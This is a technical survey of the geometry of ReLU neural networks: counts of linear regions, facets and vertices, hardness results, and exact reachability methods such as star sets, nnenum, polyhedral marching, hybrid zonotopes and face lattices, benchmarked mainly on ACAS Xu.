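Trained networks have far fewer regions than the theoretical maximum. Hanin and Rolnick pointed this out in 2019, both for random weights and during training. Yarbrough and colleagues report the 2019 result as saying that, under certain assumptions about random weights, the expected number of regions grows like $m^d/d!$, where $m$ is the total number of neurons. The formula does not depend on how the neurons are arranged in layers. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) takes such observations as a sign that only a small fraction of all possible weights reach the theoretical maximum.

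In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) trained small networks to separate three clusters of points and listed all regions of each network. The table shows the average number of regions for networks with five inputs and 16 neurons per layer, next to the product bound and the one-layer formula for the same total number of neurons.

| Hidden layers | Measured regions | One layer with as many neurons | Product bound |
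|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,885 | 6,885 | 6,885 |
| 2 | 269,000 | 242,825 | 47 million |
| 3 | 1.78 million | 1.93 million | 326 billion |
| 4 | 5.03 million | 8.30 million | $2.2 \times 10^{15}$ |

The one-layer formula predicts the measured counts to within a factor of two, while the product bound for four layers overestimates them by a factor of more than 400 million. Depth therefore added hardly any regions beyond what the extra neurons would have added in a single layer.

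These counts cover the whole input space. Yarbrough and colleagues counted regions in bounded domains, mostly for networks from a verification competition:

| Network | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Regions | One-layer formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-Index | 1 | 640 | 236 | 641 |
| TaxiNet | 2 | 1,064 | 280,217 | 566,581 |
| Stanford Bunny | 3 | 48 | 31,168 | 18,473 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 39,835 | about 20 billion |
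| LunarLander RL | 8 | 128 | 734 | about 1.5 trillion |
| Rejoin RL | 8 | 512 | 6,370,164 | about $10^{17}$ |

The Stanford Bunny network has more regions than the one-layer formula gives, so the formula is only a rough guide for deep networks, not a limit. LunarLander RL has 734 regions, while the formula gives more than a trillion. Gaines and Bi tried to list the regions of a network for predicting house prices, also with 8 inputs and 128 hidden neurons, and stopped after 8 million. The two networks were trained differently, but much of the difference in counts is probably because the house-price search was not confined to a bounded set.

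The same effect appears within ACAS Xu. Tran and colleagues needed 16 to 345 pieces for the small input sets of their two properties, compared with almost 40,000 regions in the count above.

Yarbrough and colleagues also timed three programs that all produce inequalities for every region. On a 64-core processor, Relucent took 1,212 seconds for ACAS Xu, Reachable Polyhedral Marching took 350 and Hyperlyve took 8. The regions were the same, so the difference is entirely in the time per region. Hyperlyve finds the facets of a region with Qhull, crosses them to reach its neighbours, and processes different parts of the input space in parallel. Rejoin RL has 160 times as many regions as ACAS Xu. Hyperlyve took 940 seconds to process them, about 0.15 milliseconds each, and the other two programs did not finish within an hour.

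Published counts can differ because researchers define a linear region differently. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions in the literature. One of their small examples has 3 regions by some definitions and 7 by another, because neighbouring activation patterns can give the same affine function and some patterns occur only on a lower-dimensional set. A method that cuts at every activation hyperplane has to process the patterns, so its running time depends on the larger counts.

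Computing the number of regions in advance is also hard in general. Stargalla and colleagues prove that exact counting is #P-hard even with one hidden layer. (#P is the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem.) In general position, the one-layer formula gives the count for the whole input space directly, so the hard one-layer cases are degenerate. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one region is NP-hard.

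### Facets per region

Most of the inequalities that describe a region in input space (up to 310 for ACAS Xu) are redundant. Fukuda and three co-authors proved in 1991 that, for one hidden layer in general position, regions have on average at most $2d$ facets, the same number as a $d$-dimensional box. Gaines and Bi state the same limit for networks of any depth and almost all weights.

Their proof removes a neuron from the last layer and puts it back. The set where this neuron's input is zero consists of $F$ flat parts, one in each region it cuts, which meet along $E$ borders. The set bends where it crosses the hyperplanes of earlier layers. Putting the neuron back adds $F$ regions and $F + E$ facets, because the flat parts are new facets and each border cuts an old facet in two. Every facet belongs to two regions, so the average number of facets per region stays at or below $2d$ if $E \le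 (d-1)F$. This inequality follows from the same theorem in dimension $d-1$.

However, the inequality can fail for a bent surface with many holes. Suppose the first layer of a network with three inputs cuts a large block of space into unit cubes. A weighted sum of ReLUs can produce a zigzag function $t$ that runs between −½ and ½ and turns at every integer. A second-layer neuron with the input $t(x_1) + t(x_2) + t(x_3) - c$, for small $c$, cuts every cube in a hexagon. Neighbouring hexagons share their sides, so $E$ is about $3F$, but the proof requires $E$ to be at most $2F$. Many such neurons with slightly different $c$ cut each cube into slices. All but the outermost slices have eight facets, two hexagons and six sides, so the average number of facets per piece approaches 8 instead of 6 as neurons are added. Small changes to the weights preserve this structure, so restricting the claim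 to "almost all weights" does not rule out the counterexample.

For deep networks, $2d$ is not a guaranteed limit, but it is close to the average number of facets that Gaines and Bi measured in trained networks. With four layers of 16 neurons, the average was 7.85 facets for four inputs and 9.80 for five. The most common number was just below $2d$, with a tail of regions that had more facets. Regions that contained training data tended to have more than $2d$ facets, both in the house-price network and in the final layers of two image classifiers, where the inputs had 5 and 10 dimensions. Someone who verifies a network around real data may therefore encounter regions with more facets than the average suggests.

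A bounded input set can also add a few facets. If a plane through the centre of a cube cuts it in a hexagon, each half has seven facets.

Fan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes*, sampled 8,000 points from the cube $[-1,1]^3$ and computed the regions that contained them. For an untrained network with four layers of 40 neurons, most regions had between 4 and 10 facets. They also trained a network with five inputs and two layers of 20 neurons to predict which COVID-19 patients were at high risk. After training, no region they found had more than 22 facets. Sampling points favours large regions, so these counts may miss small ones.

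Their largest test used a modified LeNet-5, a convolutional network trained on MNIST, with 784 inputs and 26,796 inequalities per region. Testing so many inequalities would take too long, so they estimated the number of facets by "hit and run". This method follows random lines from inside the region and records which inequality each line meets first. They stopped after 1,000 steps in a row found nothing new. For 200 images of uniform noise, the method found 1,677 facets on average, about 6% of the inequalities and close to $2d = 1{,}568$. (The text gives an upper limit of 2,000 facets per region, but a caption gives 5,000.) The true numbers may be higher, because random lines rarely hit a small facet. Regions around real digits may also look different.

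If ACAS Xu is typical, only about 10 of the 110 inequalities describing a final piece after 100 cuts are needed to define it. Removing the redundant ones would leave its later linear programs with about a tenth as many constraints, but would not reduce the number of pieces.

### Vertices per region

For one layer in general position, one can also calculate the average number of vertices. There are $\binom{n}{d}$ points where $d$ hyperplanes meet, and each is a vertex of $2^d$ regions, so the average region has

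$$\frac{2^d \binom{n}{d}}{\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{n}{i}}$$

vertices. This is always less than $2^d$, the number of vertices of a box. For 50 neurons and five inputs, the average region has 28.6 vertices and 9.8 facets, almost the same as a five-dimensional box with its 32 vertices and 10 facets. It takes about 59 numbers to store as inequalities and about 143 as vertices, so neither form is a problem.

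With 20 inputs and a very wide layer, the average region has close to 40 facets and a million vertices. Whether a program can store a typical region then depends on which representation it uses. Deeper networks can deviate from this calculation. For example, the inner slices of the sliced cubes have 12 vertices each, compared with 8 for a cube.

### The worst case

Deciding whether a ReLU network can reach a given set of outputs from a given set of inputs is NP-complete when linear inequalities describe both sets. Katz and colleagues published this result in 2017 with their verifier, Reluplex. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) shows that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with just one layer and simple specifications. The extended version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), covers networks that use only ReLU activations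 and supplies a polynomial bound missing from an earlier proof.

Deciding whether an output is reachable is in NP because an activation pattern can serve as a short proof of reachability. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is affine, so a linear program can check whether an allowed input with that pattern produces the output.

To see why it is hard, take a logical formula made of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", and give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. For each variable $x$, the output includes the term

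$$\tfrac12 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x),$$

which is zero if $x$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. For the clause above, it also includes $\mathrm{ReLU}(c - a - b)$, which for values of 0 and 1 is zero exactly when the clause is true. The sum of all these terms can reach zero exactly when the formula has a solution. One hidden layer and a single output are enough.

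The reachable set of this network is an interval, because the input box is connected and the network is continuous. In one dimension, the inequalities and the vertices both give the interval's two endpoints, and finding the lower endpoint is as hard as solving the formula. Therefore, unless P = NP, no choice of representation can remove the worst case.

The construction needs many inputs, and the hyperplanes $x = \frac12$ alone divide a box with $k$ inputs into $2^k$ regions. If the number of inputs and the number of layers are fixed, the product bound is a polynomial in the layer width, and an exact method can run in polynomial time. The polynomial's degree is the number of inputs times the number of layers, which is 30 for ACAS Xu.

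## Keeping every piece in the input space

No choice of representation reduces the number of linear regions, so a faster exact method has to do less work on each piece. Methods that store inequalities should avoid projection, which can turn a short list of inequalities into a very long one. Star sets and related methods avoid it by never computing a piece's outputs explicitly. For each piece, they store the polytope of inputs that leads to it and the affine function the network computes on those inputs.

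### Pulling a hyperplane back to the inputs

Let $P = \{x : Ax \le b\}$ be a polytope of inputs on which the network up to some layer acts as $x \mapsto Mx + d$. The piece at that layer is

$$\{\, Mx + d : x \in P \,\},$$

and the program stores only $A$, $b$, $M$ and $d$. At the start, $P$ is the whole input set, $M$ is the identity matrix and $d$ is zero.

The next layer's weights $W$ and bias $\theta$ map $Mx + d$ to $W(Mx + d) + \theta$, so the program replaces $M$ with $WM$ and $d$ with $Wd + \theta$. It does not change $P$, whether or not $W$ has an inverse.

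Now suppose a hyperplane $a \cdot z + c = 0$ cuts the piece. Every point of the piece has the form $z = Mx + d$, and substituting this into the equation gives

$$(a^{\top}M)\,x + a^{\top}d + c = 0.$$

This is a hyperplane in the input space, the pull-back of the original one. If $a^{\top}M$ is zero, the left side is constant on the piece, so the piece does not need to be split. For the activation hyperplane of neuron $j$, the program can read the coefficients from row $j$ of $M$ and entry $j$ of $d$. It adds the corresponding inequality to $Ax \le b$, with one sign for the active half and the opposite sign for the inactive half.

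On the inactive half, the neuron outputs zero, so the program sets row $j$ of $M$ and entry $j$ of $d$ to zero instead of performing the elimination.

In the example of the square, the two neurons give

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad d = \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ -1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

For the piece where the first neuron is active and the second is inactive, $P$ is the part of the square with $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ and $x_1 - x_2 \le 1$. The second row of $M$ and the second entry of $d$ become zero. Fourier–Motzkin elimination needed seven inequalities to find this piece's output segment, but here the program never computes the segment. To find the largest first output, it solves a linear program that maximises $x_1 + x_2$ subject to the six inequalities of $P$. The maximum is 2, at the input (1, 1).

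A neuron can have different pull-backs on different pieces. Suppose a neuron in the second layer has the input $y_1 + y_2 - \frac12$. Its hyperplane pulls back to the line $x_1 = \frac34$ where both neurons of the first layer are active, and to $x_1 + x_2 = \frac12$ where only the first is active. The two lines meet at $(\frac34, -\frac14)$, on the border between the two regions, so the points where the neuron's input is zero form a bent line.

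In an ACAS Xu network, every polytope now has five dimensions, although the layers have 50 neurons. An inequality takes 6 numbers instead of 51, and each linear program has 5 variables instead of 50. Updating $M$ and $d$ for a layer takes 15,000 multiplications. If the input set is not flat, the algorithm doesn't have to look for hidden equations, because cutting $P$ does not lower its dimension, even when the piece becomes flat.

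The dimension of the input is a drawback for an image classifier with 784 changing pixels. If the first layer has 100 neurons, a piece has at most 100 dimensions after that layer, but $P$ and every later linear program have all 784. Working with 784 dimensions is still much better than eliminating 684 variables.

### An implicit output set

With this representation, the program has no list of inequalities or vertices for the outputs. To test whether a piece contains an output $y$, it has to solve a linear program to find an $x$ with $Ax \le b$ and $Mx + d = y$. Listing the facets or vertices of the output polytope still requires the projection.

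The list of facets may be too long to be useful anyway. In the earlier example of a linear layer that maps a simplex to a 20-dimensional cross-polytope, the output has more than a million facets. The implicit description needs 40 inequalities, one equation and a 20-by-40 matrix.

A safety check needs neither facets nor vertices. If the unsafe outputs satisfy $Gy \le g$, the unsafe inputs in the piece are the solutions of

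$$Ax \le b, \qquad GMx \le g - Gd.$$

Solving one linear program shows whether a piece contains any unsafe inputs, and the system of inequalities describes all of them. Suppose that outputs with $y_1 \ge 1.5$ are unsafe in the example. On the piece where only the first neuron is active, this condition becomes $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1.5$, so the unsafe inputs form the triangle with corners (1, 1), (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). On the other pieces $y_1$ never exceeds 1, so this triangle contains every unsafe input of the network.

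Testing whether one piece contains another is harder when the pieces are implicit. A polytope given by its vertices is the image of a simplex, so the general test for implicit pieces includes the coNP-complete case that Freund and Orlin identified. The exact algorithm for star sets skips this test and keeps four pieces in the example, while stepReLU keeps two. The extra pieces add computation time in later layers, but they keep a record of which inputs lead to which outputs.

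That record also matters when a network controls another system, because an exact method has to know which state led to which control signal. With implicit pieces, the state and the signal are functions of the same $x$, say $s = M_1x + d_1$ and $u = M_2x + d_2$. If the system moves from $s$ to $Fs + Bu$, the next state is

$$(FM_1 + BM_2)\,x + Fd_1 + Bd_2,$$

again an affine function on $P$. Tran and colleagues give this shared set of variables as the reason why star sets avoid the growing error of their polyhedron method in control loops.

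### Star sets against polyhedra

A star set is the same representation in different notation. Tran and colleagues took it from work on large linear systems by Bak and Duggirala (2017). It has a centre $c$, basis vectors $v_1, \dots, v_m$ and a list of linear inequalities on the coefficients $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_m$, and it contains the points

$$c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_m v_m$$

for all coefficients that satisfy the inequalities. The centre is the vector $d$ from above, the basis vectors are the columns of $M$, and the coefficients are the inputs.

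Each neuron adds at most one inequality to a star set, and the number of variables never changes.

Tran and colleagues compared star sets with the polyhedron method on 17 combinations of ACAS Xu networks and properties. Both methods used 90 cores, and the polyhedron method had a one-hour time limit. The table shows seven of these combinations. The property numbers follow the standard list of ten ACAS Xu properties, in which property 3 concerns an aircraft straight ahead and approaching.

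| Property | Network | Polyhedra (s) | Star sets (s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1_1 | over 3,600 | 1,481.2 | over 2 |
| 2 | 5_1 | over 3,600 | 17.8 | over 200 |
| 3 | 1_5 | 1,520.3 | 33.4 | 46 |
| 3 | 2_2 | over 3,600 | 43.7 | over 80 |
| 3 | 2_3 | 2,759.0 | 37.2 | 74 |
| 3 | 3_7 | 1,115.6 | 14.0 | 80 |
| 3 | 5_7 | 275.1 | 7.7 | 36 |

The polyhedron method ran out of time in 7 of the 17 cases. In the other ten, star sets were between 36 and 80 times as fast, or about 50 times on average. (The paper's own average of more than 70 also includes cases that timed out, counted as one hour.)

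This is good evidence for the representation, because both methods process one neuron at a time and ran on the same machine. It doesn't show how much of the gain comes from avoiding projections and conversions, and how much comes from solving linear programs with fewer variables.

Keeping the inputs also made it quick to find all the violations of a new property. For property 3 on network 2_8, the reachable set consisted of 421 star sets. When Tran and colleagues checked these against a different unsafe region, 60 reached it, and constructing the complete set of unsafe inputs took less than a second.

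They also let all 784 pixels of a digit image change and searched for the largest change per pixel that a network could tolerate. They considered the polyhedron method inapplicable to such high-dimensional inputs. The exact star method found the answer, 0.0036, for a network with 140 neurons, but did not finish within an hour on any of the four larger networks, which had 250 to 4,000 neurons. Star sets can easily store a 784-dimensional input set, but they don't reduce the number of pieces the network splits it into.

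### Fewer linear programs for the same pieces

Once a program no longer projects anything, much of its remaining work is solving linear programs to find the ranges of neurons. In *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020) reduce the number of linear programs solved in nnenum, a tool that also uses star sets.

For each piece, nnenum stores a box of inputs that contains $P$. Before solving a linear program for a neuron, it computes interval bounds over this box.

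Bounds of this kind can be much tighter than intervals for the previous layer, because $M$ preserves the dependencies between neurons. On the piece of the example where both neurons are active, $y_1$ and $y_2$ both range from 0 to 1. If a neuron in the next layer has the input $y_1 + y_2 - 1.5$, intervals only show that this input is at most 0.5. As a function of the network's inputs, it is $2x_1 - 2.5$, which is at most −0.5 on the whole square, so the neuron is inactive there.

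$P$ and its box share the same $M$ and $d$, so the box adds only two numbers per input. After each cut, nnenum shrinks the box using only the new inequality. Bak and colleagues also tried finding the tightest box by solving two linear programs per input, but this was slower overall on ACAS Xu. If the box does not determine a neuron's sign, nnenum uses a known point of $P$ to avoid solving one of the two linear programs where it can.

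They tested four properties on all 45 ACAS Xu networks, which makes 180 cases, with a limit of ten minutes per case. The boxes and known points raised the number of solved cases from about 120 to about 145. With further improvements and 12 threads on a laptop, nnenum solved all 180.

For property 9 on network 3_3, nnenum took 88 seconds, while the exact star method of the NNV toolbox took 12,576 seconds on the same laptop. Both programs reported 338,600 paths through the network, each of which gives one piece. nnenum was therefore about 143 times as fast with the same representation and number of pieces. This ratio is larger than any Tran and colleagues measured between star sets and polyhedra in cases where both finished. Parallel processing and the programming language probably contributed to the speedup, along with the smaller number of linear programs.

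A more recent C++ implementation of an exact star method, from Antal, Ábrahám and Masara's *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions* (2025), shows the same sensitivity. With 8 threads on a computing cluster, it took an average of 279 seconds per network for property 3 and 98 seconds for property 4. Property 1 took an average of 35,245 seconds, or almost ten hours, whereas nnenum finished every network within ten minutes. Stopping early at an unsafe output is unlikely to explain this difference, because property 1 allows "clear of conflict" scores up to 1,500, and Bak and colleagues report that on network 1_1, for example, the score always stays below 1.

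Antal and colleagues also extended the method to every activation function made of linear pieces. The program cuts $P$ at the pull-back of each breakpoint and applies the slope and constant of the relevant linear piece to row $j$ of $M$ and entry $j$ of $d$. For example, a leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small number $\gamma$ instead of replacing them with zero, so for the negative piece the program multiplies the row and the entry by $\gamma$. In all 90 tests on ReLU networks, the general and specialised versions gave the same results and the same number of star sets.

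Inequalities can also describe an unbounded input set, which the exact algorithm handles without changes. When Antal and colleagues removed the upper limit on the aircraft's own speed from property 4, the number of star sets for network 1_2 rose from 13,143 to 55,061 and the total time from 183 to 958 seconds.

### Crossing from one region to the next

Star methods start with one input polytope and keep dividing it. Reachable Polyhedral Marching instead computes one complete linear region and then moves to its neighbours. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, describe the procedure as follows:

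1. Evaluate the network at a point inside a region to find which neurons are active there.
2. With this activation pattern fixed, pull back every neuron's hyperplane to the inputs. This gives one inequality per hidden neuron.
3. Remove the redundant inequalities. Each one that remains belongs to a facet of the region.
4. For each facet, find the activation pattern on the other side, and repeat steps 2 to 4 for every pattern that has not appeared before.

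Usually only one neuron changes at a facet, but several can change together. In the example, suppose a second-layer neuron has the input $y_2$. Where both first-layer neurons are active, its input is $x_1 - x_2 - 1$, so its hyperplane pulls back to the same line as the hyperplane of the first layer's second neuron. The second-layer neuron and the first layer's second neuron therefore both become inactive when the input crosses this line. Vincent and Schwager prove that a neuron can change only if its pulled-back hyperplane coincides with the facet's hyperplane or its pulled-back inequality has become trivial, as happens when its input is constantly zero. The program therefore has to check only those neurons.

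A star method shares the inequalities from early layers among all pieces that later separate, and it can skip removing redundant ones. Marching writes down the inequalities of all neurons again for every region and has to remove the redundant ones from each list. Vincent and Schwager report that a quick bounding-box test can identify up to 90% of the redundant inequalities, which leaves fewer to check with linear programs.

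Their program uses projection only when someone asks for the output polytopes explicitly. It then solves for the input if $M$ is invertible and uses block elimination otherwise. To check safety, it computes the inputs that lead to unsafe outputs, which requires only the pull-back.

On a single core, they tested property 3 on four ACAS Xu networks and compared marching with the face-lattice method of Yang and colleagues, which works with vertices:

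| Network | Result | Marching (s) | Face lattices (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1_7 | unsafe | 0.01 | 6.66 |
| 1_8 | unsafe | 0.01 | 5.45 |
| 3_8 | safe | 19.72 | 9.35 |
| 5_6 | safe | 31.92 | 17.28 |

Marching finished almost immediately on the unsafe networks because it could stop at the first region with an unsafe input. On the safe networks it had to visit every region, and it took about twice as long as the face-lattice method.

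nnenum works layer by layer and could already give a verdict before finishing the whole computation, contrary to Vincent and Schwager's claim that no existing exact layer-by-layer method can. It follows one piece to the end of the network before returning to the others, so, like marching, it can stop at the first unsafe output. Bak and colleagues found that this order solved about 120 of their 180 cases, compared with about 90 when the program advanced all pieces together. Marching does have the advantage that it needs to keep only the activation patterns in memory and can write finished regions to disk.

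Running time can be long even when a network has few inputs. For a model of an aircraft that steers along a runway using camera images, the combined network had two inputs and 93,298 regions within the chosen domain. Marching through them took 44 hours, or about 1.7 seconds per region.

### One description for the whole union

All the methods so far store a list of pieces. A hybrid zonotope can hold the entire list in a single description. An ordinary zonotope is the image of a cube $[-1,1]^p$ under an affine map. A constrained zonotope uses only the points of the cube that satisfy certain linear equations. A hybrid zonotope also has binary variables, which can only be −1 or 1:

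$$\{\, G\xi + H\beta + c \;:\; \xi \in [-1,1]^p,\; \beta \in \{-1,1\}^q,\; A\xi + B\beta = b \,\}.$$

Each choice of $\beta$ gives one polytope, which may be empty. For example, $\frac12\xi + 2\beta$ describes two separate intervals, [−2.5, −1.5] and [1.5, 2.5]. With $q$ binary variables, a hybrid zonotope can represent up to $2^q$ pieces. Each piece is again an affine image of a polytope, and the program never projects that polytope.

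*Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* computes the exact reachable set of a ReLU network in this form. At each neuron whose hyperplane cuts the set, the algorithm forms the two halves, sets the neuron's coordinate to zero on the inactive half and joins the halves again. Each half has its own copy of the $q$ existing binary variables, and joining the halves adds one more, so the new set has $2q + 1$. A set that starts with no binary variables has 1,023 after ten cuts, for at most 1,024 pieces. In the worst case, the single description therefore grows as quickly as a list of the pieces would.

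The growth comes from joining the halves, and binary variables don't make it necessary. If a neuron's input $s$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the following constraints describe its output $z$ exactly, with one binary variable $\beta$ that is 0 or 1:

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge s, \qquad z \le u\beta, \qquad z \le s - l(1-\beta).$$

The constraints force $z = s$ when $\beta = 1$ and $z = 0$ when $\beta = 0$. An ACAS Xu network needs at most 300 of these binary variables. The description is short because it leaves finding the non-empty pieces entirely to the solver.

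Zhang and Xu claim that their description, though longer, always gives the convex hull of the reachable set when the binary variables are allowed to take all values between −1 and 1. This is true when one joins two convex sets, but their proof does not account for the cuts that follow. In the example, let the second layer output $y_1$, $y_2$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1 - 1)$. After the first layer, the relaxed set contains the point (1, 0.5), although the reachable set does not. The second layer then produces (1, 0.5, 0), which lies outside the convex hull of the true outputs. The relaxed set is still a valid approximation, but it can be larger than they claim. The exact description with binary variables is unaffected.

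For a safety check, Zhang and Xu solve one mixed-integer linear program per time step instead of one linear program for each piece. They tested this over two time steps on a system with two state variables and a small ReLU controller. Computing the reachable sets took 0.146 seconds with hybrid zonotopes and 0.312 seconds with a list of constrained zonotopes. The safety checks took 0.016 and 0.063 seconds respectively, but the two methods used different solvers. The controller has so few neurons that these times are weak evidence about larger networks, where the number of binary variables could double with every cut.

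## Methods that carry vertices and their adjacency

Star sets need linear programs to determine which hyperplanes cut a piece. A method that stores vertices instead only has to evaluate each neuron at those vertices. But it must also determine which vertices share an edge, because a cut creates its new vertices on the edges. Some methods store every face of the polytope for this purpose, and others store only a table of which vertices lie on which facets. In two dimensions, storing the corners in order is enough. A method can also store no adjacency and search for the edges again in every layer.

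### Updating a face lattice

Yang and colleagues store a polytope's face lattice, which lists all its faces and links each face to the faces one dimension lower that it contains. All other containments follow from these links. The lattice of a tetrahedron has 15 nonempty faces: 4 vertices, 6 edges, 4 triangles and the tetrahedron itself. Like star sets, the method keeps each piece in the input space and pulls the activation hyperplanes back to it, so weights and projections never change the lattice.

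Two lemmas show how to update the lattice at a cut. The first states that a hyperplane that intersects a face also intersects every face containing it. The program can therefore find the crossed edges from the signs at their endpoints and follow the links up to the larger faces. Each crossed face of dimension $k$ produces a new face of dimension $k-1$ on the hyperplane. The second lemma states that if one crossed face contains another, the new face from the larger one contains the new face from the smaller one, so the program can copy the links.

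Suppose a plane separates vertex 1 of a tetrahedron from vertices 2, 3 and 4. It crosses the three edges at vertex 1, the three triangles that contain these edges, and the tetrahedron. Cutting these seven faces produces three new vertices, three new edges and a new triangle. The half with vertex 1 is a smaller tetrahedron with 15 faces, 8 old and 7 new. The other half has 6 vertices, 9 edges and 5 facets, so its lattice has 21 faces. The update takes one pass over the faces and links, without linear programs or comparisons between pairs of vertices.

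The lemmas don't prove that the upward search finds every crossed face. It can do so only if each crossed face contains a crossing edge. This holds when no vertex lies on the hyperplane, because a path along the face's edges connects any positive vertex to any negative one, and the sign must change along some edge of that path.

The search can fail if the hyperplane passes through vertices. *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* starts the search from edges with one positive and one negative end. In the example, the line $z_1 = 0$ cuts the diamond through two opposite corners, and none of its four edges has ends of opposite signs, so the rule, read literally, leaves the diamond uncut. The earlier face-lattice paper also counts edges with an end on the hyperplane, but then several edges can produce the same new vertex, and a face that only touches the hyperplane counts as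 crossed. A safer rule is to cut a face exactly when it has both positive and negative vertices, and to reuse any faces that already lie on the hyperplane.

### Results on ACAS Xu

Yang and colleagues tested the method on all 45 ACAS Xu networks and properties 1 to 4, with 8 processors and a limit of five hours per network. They compared it with the exact star sets of NNV and with verifiers that only decide whether a property holds. These verifiers included Marabou, the successor of Reluplex, in a mode that divides the input set among the processors, and ReluVal, which bounds the outputs by interval arithmetic and splits the input box when the bounds are too wide. The table gives the total time in seconds for the 45 networks.

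| Property | Networks that violate it | Face lattices | Exact star sets | ReluVal | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 31,312 | 31 networks timed out | 467 | 99,754 |
| 2 | 39 | 255 | 31 networks timed out | 28,019 | 2 networks timed out |
| 3 | 3 | 511 | 6,619 | 759 | 1 network timed out |
| 4 | 3 | 296 | about 2,480 | 56 | 25,110 |

(For star sets on properties 3 and 4, the table adds up the times of the individual networks. The paper's own summary gives 7,457 and 1,157 seconds, which does not match them.)

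The 255 seconds for property 2 do not include computing the reachable sets. Properties 1 and 2 have the same input set, so the sets from property 1 can be reused, as Yang and colleagues point out. The detailed results confirm that they reused them, since both properties have the same number of pieces on every network, and the times for property 2 range from 0.64 to 19.5 seconds. Computing the sets again would have brought the total for property 2 to about 31,570 seconds. The star-set times for property 2 also exclude this computation, and the same 31 networks are missing.

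The comparison with ReluVal depends on how many properties one wants to check. ReluVal was 67 times as fast as face lattices on property 1 but took 110 times as long on property 2, where three networks accounted for almost all of its time. For both properties together, ReluVal took 28,486 seconds and face lattices took 31,567. Checking another property on the same inputs would probably take face lattices a few more minutes, while ReluVal might take anywhere from minutes to hours.

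The comparison with star sets is better evidence about the representation, because both methods compute the same pieces. On the 14 networks where star sets finished property 1, face lattices were between 42 and 58 times as fast. They were about 13 times as fast on property 3 and 8 times as fast on property 4. Per piece, face lattices took 1.8 milliseconds on property 1 and 1.7 on property 3, while star sets took about 100 and 22. Star sets may take longer per piece on property 1 because more hyperplanes cut its larger input set. They keep every inequality these cuts add and must include them all in each linear program, whereas a lattice drops a facet as soon as a cut removes it. The two implementations also differ in language and in how they use memory, so the representation may not explain the whole difference in speed.

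The input set of property 1 splits into 39,810 pieces for network 1_1, 1,295,596 for network 4_6, and about 17 million across all networks. The largest of these computations took 39 minutes. nnenum decided property 1 for every network within ten minutes, but it does not have to produce the whole reachable set.

Yarbrough and colleagues counted 39,835 regions for ACAS Xu in 2026, close to the 39,810 pieces of network 1_1, so they probably used the same network and inputs. If so, their program Hyperlyve took 8 seconds on 64 cores to compute the set that the face-lattice method computed in 82 seconds on 8 processors. The two methods used roughly the same amount of processor time, even though Hyperlyve stores inequalities.

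Storing vertices also makes it easy to find the unsafe inputs. For network 1_2, the inputs that violate property 2 form a union of 104 polytopes. Yang and colleagues suggest detecting violations by checking whether any vertex of a piece lies in the unsafe set. This is enough if the unsafe set is a single halfspace, as in property 1. But in property 2 it is the intersection of four halfspaces, and such a set can cross a polytope without containing any of its vertices. For example, the band $-0.1 \le y_1 \le 0.1$ crosses the square $[-1,1]^2$ and misses all four corners. They extract the unsafe inputs by cutting the piece with each halfspace in turn, which also detects every violation.

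Different pieces can be processed in parallel. Yang and colleagues compute the first few layers in one process, distribute the resulting pieces once, and have each process compute the remaining layers for its pieces. Redistributing the pieces at every layer was slow because their Python program had to copy the main process's memory each time.

### Two or three inputs, thousands of neurons

They also tested seven networks with only two or three inputs but up to 3,822 neurons, with a limit of ten hours:

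| Network | Inputs | Layers | Neurons | Pieces | Face lattices (s) | Marabou (s) | Star sets (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2 | 1 | 500 | 16,760 | 25 | 36 | 635 |
| N3 | 2 | 1 | 500 | 4,339 | 8 | 15 | 53 |
| N4 | 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 192,709 | 803 | 157 | timed out |
| N11 | 3 | 9 | 1,427 | 25,312 | 449 | timed out | 1,824 |
| N12 | 3 | 14 | 2,292 | 25,312 | 837 | timed out | 1,690 |
| N13 | 3 | 19 | 3,057 | 462,833 | 20,033 | timed out | timed out |
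| N14 | 3 | 24 | 3,822 | 236,062 | 13,991 | timed out | timed out |

Networks N11 to N14 combine a controller with a model of the system it controls, repeated over several time steps. For N2 to N4, Yang and colleagues divided the input set into 1,024 equal parts to process them in parallel. This probably increased the number of pieces, since a linear region that spans several parts counts once for each.

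Marabou was five times as fast as the exact face-lattice method on N4, a network with a single hidden layer. Marabou had to answer only one question about the network, while the face-lattice method first had to compute all 192,709 pieces. However, Marabou did not finish on the deep networks.

The time per piece is much longer here than for ACAS Xu, ranging from 18 milliseconds on N11 to 59 on N14, mostly because these networks have more neurons. The lattices can't be the reason, because polytopes in three dimensions usually have far fewer faces than in five. Divided by the number of neurons, the time per piece is 12 to 16 microseconds for the four deep networks and 6 for ACAS Xu. The deep networks' layers are also about three times as wide, so applying the weights takes nearly twice as many multiplications per neuron. Star sets do the same multiplications, which may be why their disadvantage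 shrinks to a factor of 4 on N11 and 2 on N12.

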